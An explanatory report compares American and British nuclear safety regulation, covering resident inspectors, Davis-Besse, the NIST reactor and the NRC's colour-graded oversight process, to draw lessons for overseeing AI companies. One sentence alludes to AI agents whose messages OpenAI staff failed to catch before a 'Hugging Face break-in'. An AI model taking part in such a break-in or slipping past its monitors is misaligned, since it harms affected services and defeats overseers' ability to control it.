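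| Who judges the change? | The company, or NRC staff if it needs a licence amendment | The company's reviewers and, for the most significant changes, ONR |
| Against what? | The plant's licensing basis and the NRC's rules | Whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable |

The two systems can therefore treat the same change in opposite ways. Installing a valve that could fail in an unfamiliar but fairly harmless way may require permission in the United States but not in Britain. Replacing a critical valve with a nearly identical one may need no permission in the United States, but could fall into Britain's top category because a botched installation would be so dangerous.

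In both countries the company makes the first decision about whether to involve the regulator, so it can classify a change too leniently. British inspectors check a sample of changes for this. They also look for companies that have split one large modification into several that each seem too minor to send to ONR.

### Who does the work, and who pays for it

The NERA study is useful evidence of how the British system works in practice. Radov and colleagues, who are economists, reviewed published material and interviewed inspectors and regulated companies, mostly in early 2016. They judged ONR to be "an impressive safety regulator" and reported that its reviews of new reactor designs had found problems that other countries' regulators had missed. However, ONR paid for the study, the company interviewees were all senior people with long careers in the industry, and the study did not assess the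 engineering.

According to the study, the NRC appears to charge for eight times as many full-time inspectors per operating reactor as ONR charges to EDF. EDF accepted the figure and attributed the difference to the style of regulation. In the US, the regulator does more of the analysis and recovers the cost through its fees, whereas in the UK the company does more of it and pays its own engineers.

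The comparison comes from ONR itself, and Radov and colleagues warned that it would need many refinements to be reliable. It also leaves out what companies spend on analysis, so it does not show that British regulation is cheaper overall. Still, it suggests why the British model might appeal to a government that wants to oversee AI companies but cannot hire many experts. Such a government would rely heavily on the companies' own analysis and would still need enough experts to find the mistakes in it.

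The interviews also showed how a goal-setting regime can become prescriptive. Reactor designers told the economists that ONR's reviews in effect imposed rules, and that these rules depended on the individual inspector's experience and opinions. This is a serious complaint, because a company can at least read a published rule in advance. The designers had an obvious interest in lighter requirements, but one experienced operator similarly said that goal-setting can be the better system if the two sides have a "good dialogue", and that fixed rules may be better if they don't.

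Sellafield, a huge site in Cumbria that holds some of Britain's most dangerous nuclear waste, had a similar problem. Its licence conditions set goals, but for years inspectors enforced them rigidly, which discouraged new ideas and helped slow the clean-up. ONR reorganised its work there and replaced much of the inspection team. Radov and colleagues credited these changes with a large improvement, but people at the site worried that the old habits would return.

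Inspectors also have little reason to consider cost. Their reputations depend on preventing accidents, and ONR staff told the economists that they deliberately ignored what their requirements cost. Radov and colleagues thought this would inevitably make new reactors too expensive, although they could not estimate by how much. But a company that knows its regulator considers cost has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

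### The Taskforce and the reforms of 2026

The government set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by John Fingleton, in January 2025. According to ONR (2025), the taskforce's interim report that summer praised the goal-based system for its adaptability and noted that British regulators are widely regarded as experts. The taskforce wanted to keep these strengths, but it also reported that many people in the sector thought the application of ALARP needed re-evaluating.

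The final report, in November 2025, made 47 recommendations and was much more critical. According to *Building our nuclear nation*, a briefing by Minhinick (2026) for the law firm Burges Salmon, the report called for a "radical reset" and warned that the system had made Britain one of the most expensive places in the world to build nuclear plants. The Taskforce blamed complexity, risk aversion and a habit of following procedures for their own sake.

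The Taskforce recommended new regulations under the 1974 Act that would replace the central legal test, "grossly disproportionate", with a test of what is proportionate to the risk, according to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. Under such a test, the company with the £9 million flood wall would have a good argument for not building it.

ONR (2025) replied that it was ready to remove "any unnecessary burden" while keeping rigorous safety standards. It did not publicly defend the existing system, perhaps because the government had already made its support for reform clear.

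In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, the UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations. However, it promised to define "gross disproportion" in legislation, which could be a smaller change than replacing it. It planned to finalise the definition by the end of 2026, after a consultation, and said any change must maintain the current protection of workers and the public.

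The government also wants safety cases to become short, practical documents that operators own and understand. It complained that consultants now write them to "tick boxes for regulators". This criticism matters because the operator is supposed to make its own argument. If a consultant writes the safety case and the plant's managers never use it, the company has produced paperwork for ONR but may not understand its own risks any better.

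Other reforms change who makes regulatory decisions. ONR was due to become the single point of contact for large projects that involve several regulators in March 2026. The government also plans to merge ONR with the separate regulator for defence nuclear safety, and to create a Nuclear Commission that can settle disputes between regulators. The Commission requires an Act of Parliament and would have five full-time members under the Chief Nuclear Inspector, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill*.

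Some of the work has started. Senior executives at the operators have committed to simplifying their safety cases, and the new methods should be fully in place by mid-2027, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on Nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). ONR consulted on its revised Safety Assessment Principles until 18 September and planned to publish them by the end of the year. An expert panel on tolerable risk was due to report by June, but ONR was still waiting for its findings in late July.

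The most contentious change may be to ONR's purpose. The government intends to give ONR a legal objective to further government goals for economic growth, climate and national security. Sponsorship of ONR was due to move from the Department for Work and Pensions to the energy department on 1 August 2026, according to ONR (2026). The energy department is also responsible for getting new reactors built.

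39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) questions how much the reforms might reduce regulatory independence. The government says the reforms are "not deregulation" and that British standards will stay in line with international norms. There is a reasonable case for letting a regulator consider the harm of not building a power station. But Britain is now moving slightly towards combining the promotion and regulation of nuclear power, which the United States separated in 1974.

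## Resident inspectors: their work, powers and record

In both countries, the company keeps most of the records that inspectors read, so the regulator needs a way to check them against conditions at the plant. Since the late 1970s, the NRC has done this partly by giving inspectors an office on the site.

### From regional visits to residence

Before then, NRC inspectors travelled to the plants from five regional offices. They spent only about 25% of their time on site and most of the rest in the office, preparing for inspections and writing them up, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). The report came from GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO observed that this system of inspection relied heavily on the reactor owner's competence and the accuracy of its documents.

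The Atomic Energy Commission began testing a different arrangement in June 1974, when it moved two inspectors to places where they could cover four reactor sites between them. The trial ran until October 1976, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014), an article by a former instructor at the NRC's training centre. The agency's inspection office concluded that the arrangement made better use of inspectors' time. The head of that office, Volgenau, compared five ways of using resident inspectors and then asked the commissioners, in *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (1977), to put inspectors on site full-time.

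The staff argued that a resident could watch maintenance and tests instead of reading about them, and would be at the plant or nearby when something went wrong. Specialists from the regional offices would still visit, and the resident would refer difficult problems to them. The commissioners agreed, and the first 20 inspectors moved to their plants in 1978.

The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 put the NRC under great pressure to expand the programme. The agency had wanted 49 residents in place that fiscal year but managed only 40, according to its 1980 evaluation. By 1981 every operating site had at least one.

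### What GAO found in 1979

GAO supported the new programme but found that NRC officials disagreed about what residents were for. If a resident in the control room during an accident saw that a safety valve was open when it should be closed, some officials thought the resident should only observe, and others thought the resident should do more. They also disagreed about whether a resident who notices a problem that is about to become a violation should warn the company or wait and issue a citation.

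An inspector who warns the plant about a problem may prevent it, which is presumably why the inspector is there. But an inspector who gives a lot of advice becomes partly responsible for how the plant runs, and may later find it awkward to criticise a decision that followed their advice.

The residents had limited training. They spent seven days on a control-room simulator, compared with two to three months for a reactor operator, and the simulator for pressurised water reactors copied only one manufacturer's design. The NRC also gave residents so many routine checks, mostly of records, that they had little time to look around for themselves. One inspector complained about the "cookbook nature" of the procedures and feared missing something important while completing them.

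Residents spent 20 to 25% of their time on clerical work. Some spent six to eight hours a week fetching the post, because the NRC feared a company might tamper with letters delivered to the plant. The NRC sent some inspectors to the sites where people were most willing to live, even though its regional offices had informal lists of the worst-performing plants. GAO wanted those plants to get residents first.

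### A resident's work today

The programme had about 150 residents in 2022, including some at fuel factories and new reactor construction sites, according to the NRC. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, walk through the plant and watch crews test or repair important equipment. They also read the company's records of its own problems to see whether it has fixed them. Employees can bring them safety concerns in confidence, and the residents make the NRC's first assessment of any incident. The NRC publishes their assessments in quarterly reports, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*.

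If an emergency generator fails, an inspector who visits a month later can check the logbook to see whether the company repaired it in time. A resident inspector can also watch the mechanics, ask why the same part failed in the spring, and notice that the second generator is making an odd noise.

Residents mostly work normal hours, with some inspections at night and at weekends. GAO calculated that round-the-clock coverage would take as many as five or six inspectors per plant, and thought this unnecessary unless the NRC gave residents a more active role in accidents. At fuel facilities with only one resident, the NRC's inspection manual allows up to ten working days in a row without anyone covering the site.

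Many residents used to work in the nuclear industry or on the Navy's reactors, and others come straight from university. The NRC trains them at plants and at a technical centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Before they qualify, a board of at least three people examines how they would handle situations they are likely to meet. They then take a refresher course on their type of reactor every three years.

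The NRC has not always matched training to postings. Lochbaum taught a new graduate who did very well on boiling water reactors, but the agency then sent the graduate to a plant with a pressurised water reactor. In a 2014 survey by the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, 79% of residents thought their continuing training was adequate, but only 52% said they received timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions.

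That help has to come from elsewhere in the agency. Residents report to a branch chief in a regional office, who typically oversees several plants, and the regional office reports to headquarters. A resident who finds something odd must recognise that it might matter and persuade a supervisor some distance away to send a specialist.

### What 10 CFR 50.70 guarantees

Resident inspectors have a legal right to be on site under 10 CFR 50.70. The rule, as FindLaw reproduced it in January 2025, requires licence holders to let the NRC inspect their records, premises, activities and nuclear materials. It also contains three provisions that make a permanent presence practical.

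The company must provide a rent-free office for the NRC's exclusive use. The rule suggests 250 square feet at a site with one reactor, and the office must be private enough that nobody can see or overhear the inspector at work. The company pays for heating, lighting and cleaning, and the NRC supplies the furniture and communications equipment.

The company must also give the resident "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". This wording was unchanged in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that tracks federal regulations. The company cannot insist on an appointment, but the inspector must still show identification and comply with the plant's controls for security, radiation and personal safety. The NRC has interpreted the rule to mean that inspectors can enter most areas immediately and without an escort. Dario Amodei's promise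 of "employee-like" access for outside evaluators at Anthropic sets much the same standard.

A power plant must ensure that its employees and contractors do not tell others that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. For example, the guard at the gate must not call the control room. This rule addresses a weakness of the old system, in which regional inspectors often needed as much as 30 minutes to get into a site, which gave managers time to prepare.

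### What a resident can order

Section 50.70 gives inspectors the right to see the plant but not to run it. A resident who finds a serious problem tells the plant's managers and NRC management, and the agency decides whether to take enforcement action. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains that the NRC can order a company to shut its reactor down if the company is not meeting its licence conditions and the plant poses an undue risk. Senior officials exercise that authority for the agency.

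Nobody GAO interviewed in 1979 thought a resident should ever take over the controls, because the company's operators knew them far better. A resident who believes a reactor should be shut down therefore has to persuade either the company or the NRC.

That is often easier than it sounds if the plant has broken a specific limit in its licence, such as the time allowed for repairing a generator. But if the resident is only uneasy about some rust, there is no deadline to cite.

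### Keeping residents independent

An inspector who works at one plant for years may begin to see things as its managers do. GAO expected residents to be on first-name terms with many employees, and worried that they might start to defend the plant against outside criticism. Residents might also take such criticism as a judgment of their own inspections.

The NRC's early code of conduct intruded on inspectors' family lives. Inspectors had to be careful about the clubs their wives joined and the best friends their children made, even though plant employees might be the only people in a small town with similar interests. The current restrictions are milder. The NRC discourages residents from social activities that involve plant employees, and residents must tell their managers about any existing relationship with plant staff or contractors.

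Having a second resident also helps. In its 1980 evaluation, the NRC called the presence of colleagues the best way to reduce the risk. The NRC (2026) manual for fuel facilities also requires residents there to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, so that they can compare it with their own.

The most disputed safeguard is the limit on how long an inspector may stay at one plant, originally five years. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) accepted that relocating inspectors helped keep them objective. But residents needed one to two years to learn a plant fully, so an inspector on a five-year posting would be less than fully proficient for 20 to 40% of it. GAO also feared that experienced inspectors would resign rather than move their families again.

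From 1997, resident inspectors could stay at one site for no more than seven years. The NRC's commissioners raised the limit to ten years in September 2025, citing "continued difficulty in staffing" the positions (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025) similarly argued in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the seven-year limit made the posts hard to fill. In June 2025, the NRC was advertising for senior residents at seven sites.

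The commissioners also made the job more attractive by letting residents telework full-time for up to three years at the end of a posting and by opening applications to people with general physical science backgrounds as well as engineers.

The ten-year limit has exceptions, which carried over from the earlier seven-year limit. NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that one agency manual had set a strict seven-year limit while newer guidance from 2024 allowed exceptions. The NRC resolved the inconsistency by deleting the strict version.

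The longer limit is easier to justify as a way to ease a staffing problem than on the grounds that inspectors will stay independent. NRC staff concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. But in 1983 GAO thought the agency had only limited means of measuring objectivity, and the follow-up study that the commissioners requested concerns recruitment and retention. Even so, leaving a post vacant is clearly worse than keeping an inspector who has lost a little objectivity.

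### Site inspectors in Britain and residents at weapons sites

The United States is the only country that requires at least two full-time resident inspectors at every operating plant, according to *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, an article from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade body. ONR also assigns inspectors to particular sites, but they visit rather than work there full-time. They learn about the plant from those visits, ONR's specialists and the company's safety case.

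However, a British inspector has more individual authority than an American resident inspector. Under the Energy Act 2013, ONR's inspectors can enter a site and require people to answer questions. An inspector who believes that an activity risks serious personal injury can stop it by serving a prohibition notice. An American resident is at the plant far more often but has to ask the NRC to issue an order. So a country can have inspectors who are often on site but have little individual authority, or the reverse.

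The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has resident inspectors but no regulatory power, so it does not license sites or fine anyone. Congress created it in 1988 to provide independent advice on safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. DNFSB's *Resident Inspectors* describes staff who gather information on site, brief the Board and often resolve problems by giving informal feedback to the people who work there. The Board can make formal recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who may reject them.

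This arrangement can work when managers want to hear about problems, and they may talk more freely to someone who cannot punish them. But it leaves the Board with far fewer options when managers disagree with it. Outside evaluators working at an AI company by invitation are more like the Board's residents than the NRC's.

### Davis-Besse

The best-known failure of the NRC's resident programme occurred at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio owned by FirstEnergy. In March 2002, during a shutdown, workers were repairing a cracked tube that passed through the reactor vessel's steel lid when the tube tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place, but the steel beside it was gone, leaving a hole the size of a pineapple.

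The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through the crack for years, and the acid had eaten through the lid. Only a stainless steel lining remained at the bottom of the hole. It was less than a third of an inch thick and was not designed to hold the pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, the kind of accident that the emergency core cooling rule addresses. The NRC estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, but called this preliminary estimate very uncertain.

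Davis-Besse had two resident inspectors while this was happening. They and their colleagues had plenty of clues:

- Unexplained leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. Much of this came from a faulty valve, but after the company repaired it the rate remained between 0.15 and 0.25.
- The company had to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the containment building 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Previously they had seldom needed it.
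- Filters in the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times. They also collected rust.
- In 2000, according to a FirstEnergy official, the company showed one of the residents photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid itself.

That resident did not remember the photographs, but told GAO they would not have seemed significant at the time. The other resident thought it quite possible he had read the report containing them, and said he would have assumed FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting. FirstEnergy did not clean it, although its records indicated that it had.

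This last detail is close to the original argument for having residents, because the lid was clean according to the records, and somebody on site could have gone to look. But neither resident had a reason to pick that job out of the hundreds done during a refuelling shutdown, and the company was producing several hundred problem reports a month.

GAO blamed the NRC's failure on three things. The inspectors did not know that acid and rust could be signs that the lid was corroding. They and their regional colleagues did not pass the information to specialists who might have known. And the regional office was short-staffed and busy with other plants, partly because the NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer. For much of the relevant period, the regional engineering post responsible for Davis-Besse was vacant.

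The NRC's own review, the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, was just as critical and concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the NRC and the industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks, FirstEnergy for neglecting safety problems, and the NRC for never connecting the clues. The two reviews differ slightly on the residents. The NRC task force found that the senior resident knew about the deposits in 2000 and did not tell his supervisor, whereas GAO reported that a resident had told regional officials about conditions at the plant and that they sent no extra help.

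A detailed rule made things worse in one respect. The plant's licence allowed up to one gallon a minute of unidentified leakage, and the rate was easy to measure, so inspectors found a rate of 0.2 reassuring. The same licence prohibited any leak through the reactor vessel, but nobody knew where the water was coming from.

The NRC's power to shut the plant down did not help much either. In August 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks at another plant, the agency asked FirstEnergy to inspect its tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March. The NRC drafted a shutdown order but agreed to let the reactor run until mid-February. GAO found that the agency had no guidance for this kind of decision and had barely recorded its reasons. GAO's consultants concluded that the NRC's risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency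 normally accepted.

Davis-Besse is therefore weak evidence against having resident inspectors, since they were among the few people at the NRC who saw the clues. It is much stronger evidence that having inspectors on site is not enough. They also needed to know what rust on a reactor lid could mean, or to have an easy way to ask someone who did. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem with the agents' messages before the Hugging Face break-in.

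After 2002, the NRC trained its inspectors on boric acid and cracking. Under changes to its inspection programme in 2026, the NRC says residents will take over some work from visiting specialists so that regional teams can be smaller and travel less. The commissioners have told staff to train residents for the additional subjects as needed. The NRC will also send a team for a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years instead of every year. NEI puts the overall reduction in direct inspection hours at about 40%, counting earlier reforms. Each plant will keep its two residents, the most visible part of the system. But at Davis-Besse the NRC was short of expertise even though it had people on site, and the new arrangement relies more on residents and less on visiting specialists.

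### The NIST reactor

The NRC does not station resident inspectors at research reactors, so one in Maryland offers a rough comparison with sites that have them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the reactor to produce neutrons for experiments. In January 2021 the reactor's operators failed to latch a fuel element into place while refuelling. The element shifted, and when they restarted the reactor on 3 February, the element got too little cooling water and partly melted.

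The accident contaminated six people, who went home the same day after being cleaned. The radiation dose outside was less than 0.5% of the yearly limit for the public. Regulators gave permission to restart the reactor more than two years later.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023) found that inspectors had planned their visits mainly to meet annual requirements, not to coincide with risky work. The operators refuelled about eight times a year, but in the five years before the accident no NRC inspector watched them check the latches after moving fuel.

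A resident would have had many chances to watch, but watching might not have been enough, because the operators themselves could not see the latches. They relied on their tools and experience, and began to check with a camera only after the accident. The NRC's visiting inspectors also missed clear warnings on paper, a different failure from Davis-Besse, where the residents needed to look beyond the paperwork. Between 2016 and 2020 the inspectors at NIST reviewed records that showed unlatched fuel elements, as well as procedures without adequate steps for checking that the elements were latched. They also failed to follow up NIST's own audits, which had criticised its training and safety culture.

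The inquiry found similar problems elsewhere, including at the University of Texas, which had run its reactor for nine months with improper fuel (Thomas, 2023, *Watchdog Criticizes Regulators' Oversight of Research Reactors*). Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC must impose only the minimum regulation that research reactors need. These reactors are also usually small, so a permanent inspector at each would be hard to justify.

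A cheaper remedy is to send inspectors when risky work is being done. After an accident with a fuel container in 2018 at San Onofre, a retired plant in California, local congressman Mike Levin proposed a law requiring an NRC inspector on site whenever a retired plant moves its used fuel into dry storage. Exchange Monitor reported that he reintroduced the bill in July 2025. An inspector who visited NIST for each refuelling would have seen more of the risky work than one who came on a date chosen to suit the annual schedule. This approach only works if the regulator can tell in advance which days are dangerous, but the damage at Davis-Besse happened slowly while the reactor was running normally.

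### Whether residence makes plants safer

No published study appears to isolate the effect of stationing inspectors at a plant. The NRC says that residents have "directly contributed to plant safety" for 50 years. This is plausible, but the NRC does not compare plants that had residents with similar plants that lacked them.

The evidence for the programme was poor from the start. GAO noted that the 1977 study behind it had used "very subjective criteria", and found that the NRC had no good measure of whether any of its inspections worked. Violation counts were the obvious measure but were hard to interpret. One resident had reported 14 violations in a year and another only 2. One NRC official speculated that low numbers meant residents were losing their objectivity, and another thought residents might be passing violations to regional inspectors to report, but a low number could also mean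 that a plant was well run.

Later reviews did not settle the question. When the NRC (1980) sent its evaluation to the Senate, it warned that it had too little experience to say much. GAO's *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985) drew on a survey of inspectors and company officials. Their opinions are useful, but they all had a stake in the system.

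There have been two rough natural experiments. The first came when the programme was introduced, and some plants had residents while others were still waiting. Differences between the two groups may not be due to the residents, because the NRC chose some sites where inspectors had volunteered to go, and the Three Mile Island accident led it to change its requirements for every plant at about the same time.

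The second was the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, when residents did much of their work remotely. This is also hard to interpret, because the change affected all the plants at once, companies postponed some maintenance, and the residents already knew the people and equipment they were overseeing from home. Serious accidents are so rare that even a large increase in risk would probably not have caused one in that time. The pandemic could at most show whether experienced residents can manage with fewer visits for a while, not how well a regulator would do if its inspectors had never worked at the plant.

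## How the Reactor Oversight Process turns findings into consequences

A resident inspector who finds a broken generator cannot order the company to do anything, so the consequences depend on how seriously the NRC takes the problem. Until 2000, the NRC graded plants through its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. People saw the grades as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper for the commissioners. The agency also relied heavily on fines, which often came long after the violation and cost much less than the repairs, according to the NRC's *ROP Framework*.

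In April 2000 the NRC replaced this system with the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP). The NRC wanted to grade each problem by how much it increased the risk of an accident, and to decide in advance how it would respond to each grade.

### Cornerstones, indicators and inspections

The ROP covers three broad areas, which the NRC divides into seven "cornerstones":

- **Reactor safety** has four cornerstones: preventing events that could start an accident, keeping emergency systems ready, keeping the barriers around the radioactive material intact, and preparing for emergencies.
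- **Radiation safety** has two, one for workers and one for the public.
- **Safeguards** has one, which is protecting the plant from sabotage and intruders.

A backup generator belongs to the second cornerstone, because the plant needs it to run emergency equipment if the grid fails.

One of the NRC's two sources of information is the set of performance indicators that companies send it every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, says it sat on a panel that evaluated the pilot programme. Its *Reactor Oversight Process* (2011) explains that the NRC used past results to set the lowest threshold for each indicator, at a level that 95% of reactors were already meeting. The higher thresholds mostly reflect risk.

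The other source is the baseline inspection programme, which every plant receives however well it performs. Inspectors look at areas that the indicators miss, check the company's figures, and review how well the company finds and fixes its own problems. Until the recent cuts, the programme took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors.

### Core damage frequency

The NRC grades most reactor safety problems by estimating their effect on core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's fuel. A frequency of 0.00001 means an average of one such accident in 100,000 years of operation. Engineers calculate it by listing the ways an accident could start, estimating how likely each safeguard is to fail, and adding up the frequencies of all the combinations that end in damage.

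Suppose a plant has two backup generators and loses grid power once every 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. One generator is broken. The other fails 1 time in 100 when needed. When it does fail, the operators fail to restore power in time in 1 case out of 20. The frequency of core damage from this chain of events is 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.00002 a year. If the first generator were working and also failed 1 time in 100, the frequency would be 100 times lower. The broken generator has added almost 0.00002 a year to the plant's core damage frequency.

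These numbers are invented, and a real model includes thousands of combinations. It also depends on decades of data about how often pumps, generators and power lines fail. AI has no agreed measure of this kind.

### How a finding gets its colour

The current procedure is in the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual that took effect on 18 May. The inspector first has to identify what the company did wrong. If a generator breaks, for example, the finding might be that the company's maintenance instructions were inadequate and that this caused the breakdown. If the company did nothing wrong, there is no finding, and the NRC deals with the fault through other processes.

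The inspector then uses a set of questions to decide whether the problem is minor. If it is not, it becomes a finding, and the inspector uses further questions to decide whether its significance is clearly very low. If so, the finding is green and needs no further risk analysis. Risk analysts can examine other findings in detail, and a panel of officials decides on a preliminary colour for any that might be above green. The company can appeal against the final colour. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem, so the company will usually have repaired the generator long before it learns the final colour.

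For findings that the NRC can express as a change in core damage frequency, the thresholds are:

| Colour | Significance | Increase in core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in a million |
| White | Low | More than 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Moderate | More than 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

A second set of thresholds, each ten times lower, applies to accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material early. Findings about security, emergency planning and radiation protection often have no numerical risk estimate, so the NRC grades them using written criteria.

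Core damage frequency rises by 0.00002 a year while the generator is out of service. If it is out for 30 days, the NRC multiplies that figure by 30/365, which gives an increase of about 0.0000016, or 1.6 in a million, so the finding is white. It would have been green if the generator had been out for 18 days or less, and yellow, but not red, if it had been out for between about six months and a year.

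The NRC counts the time from when the generator stopped being able to do its job until it is repaired. The plant's licence may allow only three days for repairs, so a generator that was out for 30 days had probably been broken for weeks before anybody noticed, which is a good reason to ask what was wrong with the company's tests.

### From colours to consequences

The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how to respond to findings. The version below is from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), which the agency revised in May.

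| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC inspects | Who meets the company's managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the company identified itself | The baseline programme | No special meeting |
| 2 | Any other white results | The company's analysis of what went wrong | A branch chief or division director |
| 3 | One yellow result | The same, plus whether the problem extends further | The head of the regional office, or a delegate |
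| 4 | Several yellow results, or one red | The breadth and depth of the plant's problems, including its safety culture | The NRC's top staff official or a delegate, and the commissioners |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Safety culture, while the plant is shut down | The NRC's top staff official or a delegate, and the commissioners |

The white generator finding would put the plant in column 2. The company would investigate the causes, inspectors would review its work, and a mid-level NRC manager would discuss the results with the company. This response is fairly mild, though the company would pay for the extra inspection through the NRC's fees.

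When a plant is in column 4, the NRC must issue a letter setting out the improvements the company has promised. The plant stays in that column until inspectors have confirmed the improvements, even if the original findings are closed. The NRC must also consider stronger measures, including ordering the plant to shut down, but it does not have to use them.

The NRC uses its judgment to decide whether a plant belongs in column 5, and no combination of colours puts one there automatically. It places a plant there if it no longer has reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public, for example because managers have repeatedly failed to fix serious problems. It must then order the plant to shut down. The NRC's routine responses are more predictable, but the agency's top staff official can approve a departure from the matrix and must then tell the commissioners.

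Most violations that the NRC grades by colour do not lead to a fine. The agency generally reserves fines for conduct such as punishing workers who raise safety concerns or deliberately misreporting information. It could therefore fine a company that falsified its generator tests, even if the risk was tiny. This makes sense, since the system depends on companies giving the NRC accurate information.

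The NRC posts each plant's indicators, findings and inspection reports on its website. It also publishes a yearly assessment letter and holds a public meeting or other event to discuss it. Since 2004 it has withheld details of security findings to avoid helping attackers. The assessments are usually good. For 2022, the NRC (2023) placed 87 of 93 reactors in the top category and the other six in the second.

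### Disputes over the numbers

A small change in a risk model can change a finding's colour. Suppose the company with the broken generator argues that its operators, having practised with a portable generator, would fail to restore power only 1 time in 40. That halves the result to 0.8 in a million, and the finding becomes green. Operators almost never have to do this in a real emergency, so there may be no way to establish which figure is right, and a company that wants to stay in column 1 has a strong incentive to keep arguing for the lower one.

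The NRC sets a deadline for the decision and uses the best information available when it decides. Under its manual, managers balance the effort they put into an analysis against the need for a timely response. Inspectors may also drop an issue if it turns on an ambiguous requirement, would take a lot of work to resolve, and would probably be green at most. This saves time but leaves the requirement ambiguous.

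Inspectors have disagreed about which less serious (green) findings are worth recording. The gap between NRC regions in the number of green findings peaked in 2013. The agency gave inspectors new guidance and training in 2015, and the regions became more consistent. But NRC staff concluded in 2026 that the questions used to screen findings were still open to subjective interpretation. Subjectivity was also one of the complaints about the system that the ROP replaced.

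### Whether mostly green grades are reassuring

Findings above green have become rare. The annual average since 2015 has been about 70% lower than between 2000 and 2014. The NRC attributes much of this decline to improvements at the plants, though it also changed some of its thresholds for security findings.

Two measures that depend little on how hard inspectors look for problems also support the NRC's view that plants have become safer. The yearly number of "precursors", events or faults that could have led to core damage, has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as common as in the ROP's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.

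However, when nearly every plant gets the same grade, the grade does little to show which plants are getting worse. The NRC also based the indicator thresholds on how plants performed more than 20 years ago. If the average plant is now much better, it could decline a long way before any indicator turned white.

The number of findings also depends on the amount of inspection. Green findings identified by the NRC reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again over the next four years. The number of problems that became obvious because they affected the plant fluctuated much less. This suggests that inspectors working remotely missed or did not record some minor problems that they would have noted on site. A fall in findings is therefore a poor reason to inspect less. NRC staff recognised this and gave green findings less weight than the other trends when they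 proposed to cut inspections.

### Why safety culture has no colour

Safety culture includes whether managers put safety ahead of the schedule and whether workers feel able to report a mistake. The NRC looks for patterns in the causes of other findings rather than giving safety culture its own colour. A plant has a "theme" if it has at least 20 findings in a year that involve human performance, or 12 that involve how the company finds and fixes problems. The NRC opens a formal issue only if the same theme appears in three consecutive six-monthly assessments. If the issue persists, the NRC can ask the company to assess its safety culture, and officials may eventually meet the company's board.

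This is slow, and it relies on inspectors finding many separate problems that share a cause. The NRC treats workers' fear of speaking up more seriously, since a single finding can be enough if it affects more than one person. In 2006 it also strengthened how the ROP treats safety culture, and it now expects any company in column 4 to commission an outside assessment. But by then, the plant has already had at least one red result or several yellow ones.

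It would be hard to do much better with a numerical system, because nobody knows how to calculate how much a frightened maintenance crew adds to core damage frequency. An inspector who is at the plant every day may notice that people are nervous about reporting problems, but has no simple way to turn that impression into a grade.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress ordered a review of reactor oversight, and Executive Order 14300 then required the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* proposed a first set of changes in June 2025. *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* approved some of them and disapproved others.

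Two of the changes affect the Action Matrix. A white finding no longer moves a plant to column 2 if the company identified the problem itself, though inspectors still follow it up, as Safford recorded in January 2026. This gives companies a reason to look for their own mistakes, but it makes a plant's column a less reliable guide to its risk, because a problem is equally dangerous whoever finds it. In the May 2026 matrix, the commissioners also stopped white findings alone from moving a plant beyond column 2, however many it has.

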